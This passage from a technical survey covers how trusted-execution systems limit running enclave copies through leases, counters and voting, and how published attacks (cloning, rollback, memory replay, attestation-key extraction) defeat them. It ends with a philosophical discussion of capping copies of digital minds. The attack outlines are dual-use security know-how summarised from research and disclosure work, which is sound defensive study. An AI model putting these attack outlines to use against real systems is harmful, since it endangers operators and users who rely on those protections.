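The register also cannot control a program that needs nothing from it. *ReplicaTEE* (Soriente, Karame and colleagues, 2018) points out that a cloud company can start any number of enclaves on its own as long as they need no secrets.

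### ReplicaTEE

The owner of a program normally has to be online to attest each new enclave and send it secrets. This is impractical for a cloud company that adds and removes copies as demand changes. ReplicaTEE transfers the owner's job to a provisioning service, which itself runs in enclaves. The owner attests this service once, gives it the program's measurement, secret key and maximum number of copies, and can then go offline.

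The service keeps a list of each program's instances on a separate group of storage machines. Each entry contains an identifier derived from the key that the instance and the service agreed on during attestation, along with a status and the time at which the instance's lease ends. The list changes as follows:

1. The cloud company starts an instance and asks the service to admit it. The service attests the instance and records it as "attested".
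2. The service counts the running instances. If the number is below the owner's limit, it sends the new instance the secret key and the end time of its lease, and changes the status to "running".
3. When the company wants to remove an instance, the service marks it "to be deleted". The instance still counts towards the limit, because the service can't verify that the company has really stopped it.
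4. As the leases approach their end, the service renews those of the running instances. It doesn't renew the lease of an instance marked for deletion, and it removes that instance from the list.

An instance must halt when its lease ends, so step 4 should free its place only after then. The published description is ambiguous about this timing. In it, the service treats the instance as running until the lease ends, but the routine that deletes the instance's entry runs shortly before.

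In tests with three storage machines, admitting an instance took about 270 milliseconds, excluding the time needed to contact Intel's attestation service. Attestation took 260 of those milliseconds. Renewing a lease or changing a status took less than a millisecond. Programs can also keep shared data on the storage machines, such as a count of wrong password guesses, so that ten copies share one limit instead of each enforcing its own.

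The provisioning service runs on several machines. One acts as master, and another takes over if the master stops responding. A host can therefore create two masters by pausing the first until another takes over, then resuming it. Soriente and colleagues argue that two masters are harmless because they would only repeat the same step for the same instance. But they also write that every change rewrites a program's whole list, and the storage operation they describe doesn't check whether the writer has seen the latest version.

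Suppose the limit is ten, eight instances are running, and instance A is waiting. The first master reads the list, and then the host pauses that master. The second master admits A and then a newer instance, B, which makes ten. The first master resumes, admits A again and writes back its old list with A added but not B. The list now shows nine running instances, so the service can admit an eleventh. Nobody renews B's lease, so B stops when it expires, but the program can exceed its limit until then. A conditional write, like Nimble's check of the expected index, would prevent this.

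The design also assumes that at most f of the 2f + 1 storage machines misbehave. This assumption is reasonable against an intruder who has broken into part of a cloud, but not against a dishonest company that runs all the machines.

### Why a register needs leases

Without leases, a register would have to check with the old instance to find out whether it is still running. Fernandez and colleagues explain that this fails because an old instance that doesn't answer may have crashed, or the host may be blocking its messages. If the register admits a replacement, two instances may end up running, but if it waits for an answer, it may wait forever, and a genuine crash then stops the service permanently.

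A lease solves this because an instance that can't reach the register has to stop when its lease runs out, so the register only has to wait long enough to be sure the instance has stopped. Trach, Faqeh and colleagues (2021) state in *T-LEASE* that the register must consider the lease active for the whole time that the holder does. They mention limiting the number of running enclaves as one use for leases, either to enforce a software licence or to slow down password guessing.

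Suppose a lease lasts 60 seconds and each clock runs at between 99 and 101 per cent of the true speed. The worst case is that the instance's clock is slow and the register's clock is fast.

- On the slow clock, 60 seconds last 60 / 0.99 = 60.6 real seconds.
- To be sure that 60.6 real seconds have passed, the register must wait 60.6 × 1.01 = 61.2 seconds on its fast clock.
- If the instance checks its lease only once a second, it may run for one more second by its own clock. The register then has to wait 61 × 1.01 / 0.99 = 62.2 seconds.

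For a lease of length L, a checking interval P and a relative clock error ρ, the register must wait at least

(L + P) × (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

The instance must start its lease timer before it sends its request, while the register starts its own when it grants the lease. A slow network then only shortens the time the instance can use. If the instance started its timer when the reply arrived, the host could hold back the reply for an hour, and the instance would begin its 60 seconds long after the register had reassigned its place.

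Shorter leases free places sooner after a crash but need more frequent renewals. With a five-second lease and the same clocks, a replacement could start after 6.1 seconds instead of 62.2, but instances would have to renew 12 times as often.

### LLD's lease service

LLD, the system by Fernandez and colleagues that keeps a program to one running instance, follows this rule with a different measure of clock error. It assumes that no clock in the system is ever more than ε away from true time. Two clocks can then differ by at most 2ε, and the lease service admits a successor only at

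end of the old lease + 2ε + P

where P is again the checking interval. With ε = 0.6 seconds and P = 1 second, a replacement for an instance with a 60-second lease would wait 62.2 seconds, the same as in the example above. But a clock with an error of 1 per cent is already off by 0.6 seconds after one minute, and by 36 seconds after an hour, so LLD's clocks need regular correction to stay within a fixed ε.

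Each LLD instance chooses a random identifier when it starts, attests itself and requests the lease for its program. If another instance holds the lease, the new instance shuts down. Otherwise it receives the lease and then any secrets. Only the current holder can renew the lease. The same scheme could allow N instances if the service issued N separate leases for the program.

A host could also clone the lease service. LLD handles this by having the underlying database accept each update only if the same copy of the lease service made the previous one. A copy that finds another copy's identifier in the database terminates.

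The database runs on three fixed machines, and each needs a monotonic counter to keep its host from running two copies. The counter stores a number together with the identifier of the current leader:

1. A new copy reads the value (C, old identifier) and tries to replace it with (C + 1, own identifier).
2. If the write fails, another copy was faster, and this one terminates.
3. If the write succeeds, the copy waits for P + 4ε before it starts work. By then the previous leader has checked the counter, found another identifier and stopped.

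The margin is larger than for ordinary leases because both copies measure a length of time, and each measurement can be wrong at its start and at its end. Fernandez and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches all possible states of a protocol, and found no state with two active leaders. They searched with only one set of values for ε, P and the model's other constants.

LLD reduced the throughput of its own small database by 43 to 49 per cent compared with an unprotected version, mainly because of the counters. A MariaDB database server that used LLD for its leases lost less than 12 per cent of its throughput, and its delay rose by less than 12 per cent.

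LLD's guarantee depends on the trusted clock, which Fernandez and colleagues assume and leave for future work. They write that, in the worst case, an instance could query an outside time source every time it reads the clock.

### Paused enclaves and slowed clocks

An SGX enclave has no clock of its own that is safe from the host's influence. *SoK* (2025), a survey of digital clocks, attributes this to limited hardware access, since the enclave can't read a secure counter directly and can reach a network time server only through the host. ReplicaTEE was designed to use the trusted time service that came with Intel's monotonic counters, and Soriente and colleagues described that service in 2018 as available on all SGX platforms. But Intel notes that servers lack it, so ReplicaTEE's leases need another clock on the rented machines it was designed for.

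Even a perfect clock doesn't solve the problem of pauses. In the example with the 60-second lease:

1. At 59 seconds, the instance checks its lease, finds it valid and prepares a reply.
2. The host pauses the instance before it can send the reply.
3. At 63 seconds, the register admits a replacement.
4. At 90 seconds, the host resumes the old instance, which sends its reply.

The old instance checked its lease while the lease was valid. It wasn't running while paused, but from second 90 until its next lease check, two instances were running.

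The host can use a delay in the same way against a clock outside the enclave. In an example from Trach and colleagues, an enclave asks a TPM for a signed time, and the host can hold back the answer until the lease has expired. The enclave then reads a time at which the lease was still valid. Reading the signed time also takes 50 to 600 milliseconds. Intel notes that some cloud companies use a remote time server instead, but the host carries those messages too.

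A delayed time reading does not harm the register, which only has to confirm that enough time has passed. As long as the register takes its first reading after granting the lease, a delay can make it wait too long but not too briefly. The holder, however, has to confirm that not too much time has passed, and it cannot confirm this from a message that the host can delay.

The processor's own cycle counter is much faster to read, and the second version of SGX lets enclaves read it directly. But the host can interrupt the enclave, set the counter back and let the enclave continue. If the enclave runs inside a virtual machine, the host can also slow the counter.

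T-LEASE relies on the fact that the host has to interrupt the enclave before it can tamper with the counter. It combines three measures:

- The processor saves an enclave's state to a particular area of memory at each interruption. T-LEASE inspects that area to find out whether an interruption has occurred, and trusts the counter only for uninterrupted stretches.
- It times a sequence of instructions whose duration the host can't change. If the result falls outside the expected range, the counter is running at the wrong speed and the program stops.
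- It checks the lease and submits the result inside one hardware transaction, a group of instructions that the processor cancels if an interruption occurs. The host then can't insert a pause between the check and the reply.

The slowdown was at most 5 per cent in most of the configurations that Trach and colleagues tested. The last measure depends on TSX, an Intel feature separate from SGX, so the method doesn't work directly on every processor with enclaves. It also protects only the reply, because the old instance can still compute a result it can no longer send.

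Another approach, Triad, has a group of enclaves keep time together with the help of a remote time server. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, found that a host could still change the speed of its own enclave's clock. If it made the clock run fast, honest machines skipped to times arbitrarily far in the future and passed the error on. A register on one of those machines would treat every lease as expired and could fill all its places a second time while the first holders were still running. The successor protocol in *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) adds consistency checks and a clock-update method that tolerates dishonest members.

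### Aegis and Pallas: admission by vote

A group of machines can also retire an instance without measuring time. *Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, presented in February 2026) applies this to blockchains. Pallas is the protocol the machines use to agree on each new block, and Aegis decides which enclaves may vote. The enclaves are meant to stop a dishonest machine from voting for two conflicting blocks, but a cloned or rolled-back enclave could give the machine a second vote.

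Pallas divides its work into sessions, each made up of several voting rounds. A restarted enclave rejoins as follows:

1. It generates a random number and signs a request to join the next session. It can do this only once per start.
2. The machine sends the request to all the others, and the current leader puts it into a block like an ordinary transaction.
3. The group votes on the block. For each machine, it accepts only the first request for a given session. It also rejects any request with a session number no higher than that of the machine's last admission, so nobody can replay an old request to displace a newer enclave.
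4. At the end of the session, the enclaves stop voting on blocks and sign a list of the newly admitted machines with their random numbers.
5. The new session begins. An enclave can enter it only if the list contains its machine and its own random number, or if it took part in the session just before and the list doesn't mention its machine.

Suppose machine 4 is running enclave E in session 0, and its host starts a clone, E′. The group accepts the request from E′, and the list for session 1 shows machine 4 with the number of E′. That number doesn't match E's, so E can't enter session 1. It can't enter session 2 either, because it didn't take part in session 1. Only E can vote until session 1 begins, when E′ replaces it.

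Waiting for the next session thus serves the same purpose as waiting for a lease to expire. If the host pauses E and resumes it an hour later, E's votes still carry session number 0 and the others ignore them. This doesn't require accurate clocks, although the protocol uses timeouts to replace unresponsive leaders.

The group needs N = 2F + 1 machines, where F = f + u. Here f is the number of machines with dishonest hosts, and u is the number of enclaves that may be down at once. With f = u = 1, the group needs five machines. If u is zero, it needs only 2f + 1 machines, but it would need 3f + 1 if a rolled-back enclave could vote again under its old identity.

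Decouchant and colleagues assume that dishonest hosts can clone their enclaves and roll them back but can't break into them. The group can make progress only if, from some point on, messages arrive within a fixed time, and if crashed enclaves rejoin faster than an attacker can crash others. If more than u enclaves are down at once, voting stops, and the machines elect a new set of enclaves using records kept outside the enclaves. This recovery requires u to be at least f, which raises the minimum to 4f + 1 machines. Surviving such attacks therefore takes more machines than a design that uses 3f + 1 and treats every restarted enclave as dishonest, but a group using that design stalls permanently once too many enclaves have restarted.

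The abstract gives Pallas's advantage over existing protocols as up to 41 per cent in throughput and 29 per cent in latency. These figures come from a test in four European cloud regions with empty transactions and no crashes. The test compared Pallas with Damysus, the protocol on which it is built, using ROTE to protect the state of Damysus's enclaves. Damysus with ROTE had 41 per cent lower throughput and 29 per cent higher latency than Pallas, so Pallas had about 69 per cent more throughput and 22 per cent less latency. Pallas performs better because it doesn't have to copy each enclave's state to other machines at every step.

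Restarts reduce the speed, especially in large groups:

| Group | Enclaves rejoining per session | Throughput | Latency |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 7 machines | 3 | Down by up to 13% | Up by up to 17% |
| 41 machines | 20 | Down by up to 69% | Three times as long |

Neither test included dishonest machines. Pallas limits each machine to one vote, but the host of an excluded enclave like E can keep it running indefinitely. The vote limit is sufficient for a blockchain, where an enclave can do damage only through its vote.

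### Four defences in 29 blockchain systems

The systems that Wilde and colleagues examined use enclaves for four purposes: to run contracts on private data, to help a blockchain agree on its next block, to process transactions outside a slower blockchain, and to protect applications such as wallets. Wilde and colleagues also grouped the systems' defences against forking into four kinds, and many systems use more than one.

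| Defence | Systems | Remaining weakness |
|---|---:|---|
| The enclave keeps no changing state | 16 | Clones can still draw several random results |
| The enclave has a new identity at each start | 7 | Saved state can still be rolled back |
| A fixed set of clients compares its views | 2 | Clones can still draw several random results |
| The blockchain orders or stores the enclave's state | 21 | The enclave may receive an old or forked chain |

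A blockchain can serve as a register of instances, but an enclave receives the chain through its host, so it needs a connection to at least one honest member of the network to learn about the newest block. Some blockchains, including Bitcoin, can also split temporarily into two branches. Wilde and colleagues point out that this would affect Narrator, which records each machine's enclave on a blockchain to prevent duplicates. During a split, an operator could register one enclave on each branch.

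Five of the 29 systems were vulnerable to forking attacks, four through cloning alone and one through both cloning and rollback. Wilde and colleagues used test networks to try attacks on three of them (Ten, Secret Network and Phala). They informed the developers on 10 July 2024.

**Ten.** Extra enclaves give an operator extra draws in Ten's lottery for the next batch of transactions. Ten charges a fee for each enclave that joins, but this doesn't limit the number of enclaves, because an operator can pay once and run as many clones as it likes. An enclave that has joined seals the network's shared secret to its disk, and a clone on the same machine can open the file. In the test, two clones both took part, although Ten's unfinished software didn't yet return the random numbers from which an attacker would choose. Wilde and colleagues recommend that each enclave generate a new identity at every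 start and that Ten's contract on Ethereum track these identities.

On **Secret Network**, an attacker can make a user receive the wrong contract's state without controlling an enclave's host. Anyone can create two contracts with the same code, and the network gives each its own address. When a user sends a query to read a contract's state, the hash of the code is encrypted but the address isn't. Someone who intercepts the query can therefore replace the address with that of the second contract. The code hash still matches, so the enclave returns the second contract's state. In a test, the first contract held a counter at 2 and the second a counter at 1, and a user who queried the first received 1. Each contract had its own identity, but the query wasn't securely tied to it. Including the address in the encrypted part of the query fixes this.

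**Phala.** Phala usually assigns each contract to a single machine, called a worker, whose enclave seals the contract's key and state to disk. About every 45 seconds, the enclave sends a signed heartbeat message containing the number of the latest block it has processed. Other machines check these heartbeats, but the enclave itself doesn't check whether it is still connected to the network. Wilde and colleagues started a second worker from the first one's files and cut it off from new blocks. They then changed a value in the contract from false to true. The connected worker processed the change and kept sending heartbeats, while the isolated one answered queries with "false". The client couldn't tell which worker had replied, because both had the contract's key.

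### Phala's reply and the state of the repairs

Phala's *Clarification on Worker Node Cloning Attacks* (13 April 2025) rates the problem as low in severity. According to the company, the problem affects only an older product, Phat Contracts, and not its main service, Phala Cloud, which doesn't synchronize its state through the blockchain. The company also says that its developer software checks whether a worker is up to date when a client first connects, and that a random number in each query stops an operator from deceiving the client with an outdated response.

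The second argument doesn't rule out the attack. The random number proves that the worker wrote its reply after receiving the query, but an isolated clone can write a new reply from an old state. The clone in the test returned the random number correctly. The check at the first connection makes the attack harder, but as described it doesn't stop a host from connecting the client to the up-to-date worker first and sending later queries to the clone.

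Phala also announced that it would add a block number or a time to its replies. *Forking TEE-based Blockchains in the Wild*, the researchers' page about the three cases, records what each project did:

| System | Response | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Phala | Acknowledged on 13 April 2025 | On 17 May 2025, added the block number to the signed reply |
| Secret Network | Acknowledged on 28 April 2025 | In progress, with no repaired version listed |
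| Ten | Acknowledged on 30 July 2024 | Promised, with none listed |

*Forking TEE-based Blockchains in the Wild* explains that Phala's change lets a client detect an outdated reply by comparing its block number with the current one. The client has to make that comparison itself and needs a reliable source for the current number. Wilde and colleagues had also suggested that workers exchange heartbeats directly, so that an enclave could notice when it was isolated, but the page doesn't list this among the changes. An isolated clone can therefore still start, open the contract's key and run, and only a client that checks the block number will reject its answers.

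## When the hardware itself is compromised

All the remedies described so far depend on the processor to isolate an enclave's memory and keep its attestation keys secret. Nimble, for example, is only as safe as the enclaves in which its endorsers run. Since 2024, researchers have defeated both protections on server processors from Intel and AMD, in some cases with equipment costing less than 50 euros.

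An attacker who can put old data back into an enclave's memory can lower a count stored there while the enclave keeps running. If the attacker extracts an attestation key, ordinary software can pass for an enclave without following any of the enclave's rules.

### Rewinding an enclave without a restart

Most of an enclave's working memory is in chips outside the processor. The processor encrypts data on the way out and decrypts it on the way back. On current server processors this works roughly as follows:

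ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

The key and the address stay the same when the enclave overwrites the data. So if someone records the ciphertext at an address and later puts it back, the processor decrypts it to the old data without an error.

Suppose a register runs in an enclave, can admit ten instances, and has admitted nine. An attacker saves the encrypted memory that holds the list of admitted instances. After the register admits a tenth, the attacker restores the saved memory. The list again shows nine instances, so the register can admit an eleventh.

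The protections against rollback mostly act when an enclave starts, and this enclave never stopped, so it doesn't compare a file with a counter or ask a quorum for the latest state. In the restart-rollback model, it wouldn't mark its replies as suspicious. Its session keys also still work. If an attacker rewound a majority of Nimble's endorsers, those endorsers would sign an old tail together with a fresh nonce, and the application would accept the receipt.

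The register could miss a rollback of its memory even if it checked an outside counter against a number in that memory before every admission. Unlike a sealed file, which can only be restored whole, memory can be restored in part. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues) assumes that an attacker with physical access can mix old and new pages of memory. Such an attacker could restore an old list of instances and keep the current number, so the check would still pass.

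### The tree that early SGX had

*A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes the part of the processor that let the first version of SGX detect replayed memory. Each write to a line of memory raised a counter used in encrypting that line. The chip could not hold all the counters, so they were kept in ordinary memory, protected by a tree similar to the one behind Intel's monotonic counters, with a small root inside the processor. To replay a line undetected, an attacker would also have had to restore the old root, which they cannot do from outside the chip.

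Intel gave up the memory tree when it moved SGX to large servers. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why. Enlarging the tree's root increases the protected memory only in proportion to the root's size. Adding a level multiplies the protected memory by eight, but the tree then takes up more memory, and the processor has to fetch more of the tree to check each access.

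*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, says the change was meant to raise the limit on encrypted memory 2,048-fold, from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Three more levels would have raised it only 512-fold, so the root would also have had to be four times as large.

The tree had also caught aliases, which are two addresses that lead to the same place in memory. Through an alias, software could change an enclave's data from an address that the processor doesn't guard. Intel replaced this protection with two cheaper checks. One extra bit per line records whether the last write came through the protected path, and firmware searches the enclave region for aliases when the machine boots. Johnson and colleagues compare the two designs:

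| Protection | Early SGX | Server SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Against changed or replayed memory, software attack | Yes | Yes |
| Against changed or replayed memory, hardware attack | Yes | No |
| Secrecy, hardware attack | Yes | Only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once |

AMD's SEV-SNP also encrypts memory without protecting its freshness, as Wilke (2025) explains.

### Attacks that replay or redirect memory

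The **BadRAM** attack (2024) mainly affects AMD's EPYC server processors, according to Heise's *BadRAM*. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) needed only one-time access to a memory module, and about $10 of equipment. They made the module report a false size, which created aliases that let them replay encrypted memory and break SEV-SNP's attestation. AMD responded with firmware that checks for aliases.

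**Battering RAM** (2025) gets around that check by redirecting memory addresses only after the machine has booted. It uses a device that sits between the memory module and the main board and, according to KU Leuven, costs less than 50 euros. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack works against SGX and SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4, the older of the two memory types now common in servers, and lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory.

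Intel (2025) replied that its memory encryption was never meant to stop replay by someone with physical access, and that it would not register the attack as a vulnerability. It added that an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors gives some protection against aliases, and that the company Fortanix had separately reported a potential attack with a device that replays memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* likewise rules out any mitigation because the attack is outside the company's threat model.

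Attackers have also been able to rewind a running virtual machine without touching the hardware. *CacheWarp* (2024) presents a software attack that returned recently changed data in a SEV-SNP virtual machine to its earlier state. According to Shen and Qin's *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), AMD has since issued updates with a higher version number. A register can therefore refuse machines that still report the old version.

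A related attack from November 2026 targets monotonic counters. *Hello Again* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit the replay-protected counters in computers' flash chips to guess PINs for Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system. The attack requires physical access, and its test machines included the main board of a Framework laptop. The paper reports weaknesses in how both Intel and AMD use these counters. AMD's weakness exposes a computer even if its flash chip has no flaw.

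### Attacks that extract keys

**WireTap** (2025) only reads memory traffic. Because the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, an observer can learn to recognize particular values. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. The attack affects third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. Intel gave the same reply as for Battering RAM.

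**TEE.fail** (October 2025) extends this to DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for such a setup. They also needed control of the operating system, which a host already has. On a fifth-generation Xeon server with a fully up-to-date status in Intel's attestation, they extracted the key that certifies all other attestation keys on the machine. They could then sign any SGX or TDX report, even for software running outside any enclave.

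On AMD's newest servers, Chuang and colleagues extracted a program's signing key from inside an isolated virtual machine. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected and repeats that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation, also because physical attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors.

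In May 2026, Shen and Qin published an attack that needs no physical access. It affects EPYC Milan, AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP, and requires control of the host and its firmware. AMD had designed its attestation keys so that old, faulty firmware could not pose as new firmware. In outline, the firmware's version number v determines how many times the processor hashes a secret root value:

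seed(v) = Hash applied 255 − v times to the root

Old firmware receives a seed from further along the chain and can't reverse the hash to obtain a newer one. But anyone with the root can compute every seed. Shen and Qin extracted the root and could forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not released.

AMD responded on 29 April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. The vulnerability is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. Raising the version number had contained it, but that gives no protection once the root is known. A register can still refuse all Milan processors.

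### What a stolen key does to a count

Suppose a program is limited to ten copies, and a register sends secrets only to attested instances. An attacker with an attestation key can sign a report that contains the right measurement and a new public key. The report passes the register's checks, so the register records one new instance and sends the secrets.

The attacker now has those secrets outside any enclave and can start a thousand copies on ordinary computers. None of them has to check a lease or halt when the lease expires. The attacker renews the one lease on time, so the register still shows one place taken. The register still records admissions correctly, but it no longer limits how many copies run.

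Where each enclave gets a vote or a lottery ticket, the attacker can forge reports for any number of imaginary enclaves. A register can limit this by counting processors instead of enclaves. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties an attestation key to the identifier of the chip it came from. If each chip gets one vote or ticket, a stolen key gives the attacker only one. Counting processors doesn't protect secrets, since one forged admission is enough to obtain them.

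Stealing an instance's own key can be just as damaging, because any number of programs can then use that instance's place in the register. Chuang and colleagues took such a key from an enclave of Secret Network, the blockchain whose enclaves Wilde and colleagues had examined. With it, they could obtain the master key that all the network's validators share, without attacking attestation.

### Excluding physical access

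Intel and AMD leave physical security to whoever runs the data centre, although enclaves were supposed to remove the need to trust the operator. Moore, a security specialist quoted in an article carried by Wombatech (2025), was surprised that the manufacturers exclude physical access "when it's the entire point". The arrangement is still reasonable for many customers, who mainly fear remote attacks by intruders and dishonest administrators. A large cloud company also has guards, and a reputation to lose.

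One response is to have users check where a machine is. An ordinary attestation doesn't show this, so an attacker could claim that a server at home is in a guarded data centre. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organization signs the chip identifiers of the machines it manages, and a verifier compares them with the identifier in the attestation. The check takes about five milliseconds on Intel's processors. It also exposes an attacker who forges reports with a key from a machine outside the organization, because that machine's chip identifier won't be on the list.

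Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that identifies them. In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several independent organizations keep a joint registry of chips and their locations, and each addition requires a majority vote. With all these schemes, a user learns who has the machine and must then decide whether to trust that party.

### SVR3: three types of enclave

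Signal's newer PIN service, Secure Value Recovery 3 (SVR3), limits what an attacker gains from breaking one type of enclave. Connell and colleagues describe how it splits the information needed to recover each user's key among three groups of machines:

- Intel SGX in Microsoft's Azure
- AMD SEV-SNP in Google Cloud
- Nitro Enclaves in Amazon's cloud

Recovering the key takes an answer from all three groups. Each group deletes its part after a fixed number of attempts. If an attacker controls up to t of n groups and each group allows u attempts, the attacker gets at most

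⌊n × u / (t + 1)⌋

guesses. With n = 3 and t = 2, this is u. Two groups may answer without limit, but the third still stops after u attempts.

SVR3 also defends against rewound memory within each group. In the original Raft protocol, an attacker with physical access to one server could take over the group and roll back its records. Signal's modified version stays safe if an attacker rewinds up to two machines in a group. Connell and colleagues checked this with a formal model in which the attacker can replace only whole pages of memory. Some recent enclaves encrypt memory in 16-byte units, so they would need an additional safeguard.

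The service costs a quarter of a US cent per user per year, and a recovery takes 365 milliseconds. The service stops working if any one of the three groups is down. Signal accepts this risk because most users still have the key on their phones and could make a new backup.

TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD, so using two manufacturers gives less independence than it seems to. An attacker would still need access to machines in two companies' buildings, and would also have to break Amazon's system. Having separate operators therefore matters at least as much as having different chips.

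### Proteus: limiting the damage to recent entries

A shared record such as a register can't simply delete itself after a few attempts. *Proteus* (Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) presents a ledger that normally trusts its enclaves but can recover if a whole platform fails. A platform is a set of machines that an attacker could compromise together, for example because they share a processor type or an operator.

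Proteus confirms each entry twice. An entry is committed when enough machines have stored it, which is safe as long as the enclaves work. It is audited when enough machines have confirmed it to rule out a fork even if some enclaves are compromised. The audit uses the same messages as the ordinary protocol and stays within a fixed distance of the newest entry. If a platform is compromised, an attacker can roll back only the entries that are committed but not yet audited, whereas in an ordinary enclave ledger the attacker could fork the whole history.

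The number of machines must be at least

N = 2(c + f_live) + f_safe + 1

Here c is the number of machines that may crash, and f_safe is the number an attacker may control without being able to fork the audited record. The service keeps running as long as the attacker controls no more than f_live machines. ROTE's formula has the same form, but it counts individual compromised machines, whereas Proteus counts every machine on the largest platforms that might fail.

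If the largest platform has three machines and only the record's safety matters, four machines are enough. If the service must also keep running when that platform fails and one more machine crashes, it needs 2 × (1 + 3) + 3 + 1 = 12 machines.

In tests, audits took 15 per cent less time than confirmations in Autobahn, a protocol that doesn't rely on enclaves, but throughput was 11 per cent lower. A register of copies should wait for the audit before it sends out secrets. If it acted on a committed entry before the audit and an attacker then rolled that entry back, it could give the same place to a second instance, and it couldn't recall the secrets it had already sent.

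### When the owner of the machine wants more copies

Excluding physical access from the threat model makes sense if the party with access has little reason to attack. With a cap on copies, the party bound by the cap may own the machines, and breaking an enclave would let it run the extra copies that the cap forbids. The owner can work undisturbed for months on the weakest processor that the register accepts, and needs to succeed only once.

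Some blockchain networks are already in this position, because anyone whose machine passes attestation can join. Chuang and colleagues studied BuilderNet, which assembles Ethereum blocks inside TDX virtual machines, and showed that a dishonest operator could extract the network's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

Proof of location does not help against such an owner, because a company could truthfully certify that a server is in its data centre and carry out the attack there. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines.

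Spreading the register over several clouds protects the record from the owner, unless the owner runs all of them. But each admitted instance needs its secrets in the memory of the machine it runs on. SVR3 can keep its three parts on separate machines because the user's phone puts them together. A program on the owner's server has no trusted device to do this. An owner who extracts the program's state from memory can run a copy elsewhere without contacting the register again.

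Excluding physical access would be meaningful only if somebody other than the owner kept the machines, or at least controlled who could open them. The Proof of Cloud Alliance's registry partly meets this need, since it can require members to witness a machine's location in person and can use tamper-evident radio tags. The register would then accept only listed chips, and the owner would need the custodian's cooperation to attach anything to them.

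## From fresh state to a cap on running minds

Most people who want to limit the copying of digital minds are philosophers and economists, and they rarely discuss how to enforce a limit. They write mainly about future minds, such as software models of particular human brains. Counters and ledgers could help enforce a limit, but engineers built them to protect records, and a mind can be harmed even if every record is correct.

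### Why limit copies

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that, given enough hardware, a digital mind can produce an exact adult copy of itself almost immediately. A population of such minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as human populations do in centuries.

If digital minds could copy themselves freely, a government that paid everyone the same basic income would have to lower it below what a human needs to survive, towards the much smaller amount that keeps a digital mind running. In a democracy, minds that copied themselves often enough would outvote everyone else and could then rewrite the rules on taxes and property.

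Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, and they expect that societies would restrict this. Parents might have to post a bond that covers the child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. People who could duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their duplicates. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with these abilities, the same rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

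*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adds reasons that concern the copies themselves. A firm that creates minds for profit may lack a parent's sympathy and give them bad lives. Consent is a weak safeguard, because one unusually compliant mind could agree to be copied until its copies formed a huge exploited underclass, and other minds might never be asked. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an early economic analysis of copied brains, warns that pirates who steal a single copy of someone might force millions of copies to work as slaves in hidden places.

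These worries need different kinds of enforcement. To divide one vote among all copies of a voter, a government needs a complete list of the copies that claim a vote, and a copy that stays off the list gets no vote. A pirate keeps copies off the list on purpose, so protecting those copies requires controlling what runs.

### Why not

Hanson would rather tax copies than forbid them. In his account, a brain model, or upload, agrees to be copied if the copy can expect to earn enough for a life worth living. Wages fall as copies multiply, but total wealth rises. People who own shares in the firms that lend to uploads could gain more from their investments than they lose in wages, and a tax on copies could compensate the rest. He also argues that delaying the change would make it more abrupt and more unequal, because computers would be cheaper by then.

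Each upload would be poorer, but Hanson takes their decision to copy as evidence that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one. Hal Finney objected, in a message that Hanson (2000) quoted on a mailing list, that each upload's decision to copy also lowers the wages of other uploads. Because those others did not choose this result, Finney's objection supports some restraint on copying, though that restraint could be a tax rather than a cap.

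Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em* that regulating copies would take strong global coordination and strong surveillance, which he considers hard to manage. A low cap would also shut down the economy he describes, in which short-lived copies do most of the work, many of them on tasks that take about an hour of their own time.

Some moral views also count against limits. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if creating good new lives has great value, then failing to create vast numbers of happy digital minds would be a catastrophe. If morality concerns only people who already exist, nothing is lost by not creating them. How much harm a cap would do therefore depends partly on which view is right, a question population ethics has not settled. It also depends on whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, which Shulman and Bostrom leave open.

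### The right to a single timeline

No one seems to have published a proposal to use enclaves to cap the number of running minds, so this application is inferred from systems built for databases and blockchains. The closest proposal is *Secure homes for digital people*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It would give digital people control over their own copying, but a cap would also have to apply to people who wanted more copies of themselves.

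Christiano's scheme needs a small tamper-resistant device with a secret key and a counter k. For every input x to the person, the device signs the pair (x, k) and increments k. The person's program advances only if the signature is valid and k matches the number of the next step. A host that saves a snapshot therefore cannot try a billion different inputs on it until one gets the desired response. To make a permitted copy, the person obtains the public key of a second device and starts the copy with that key.

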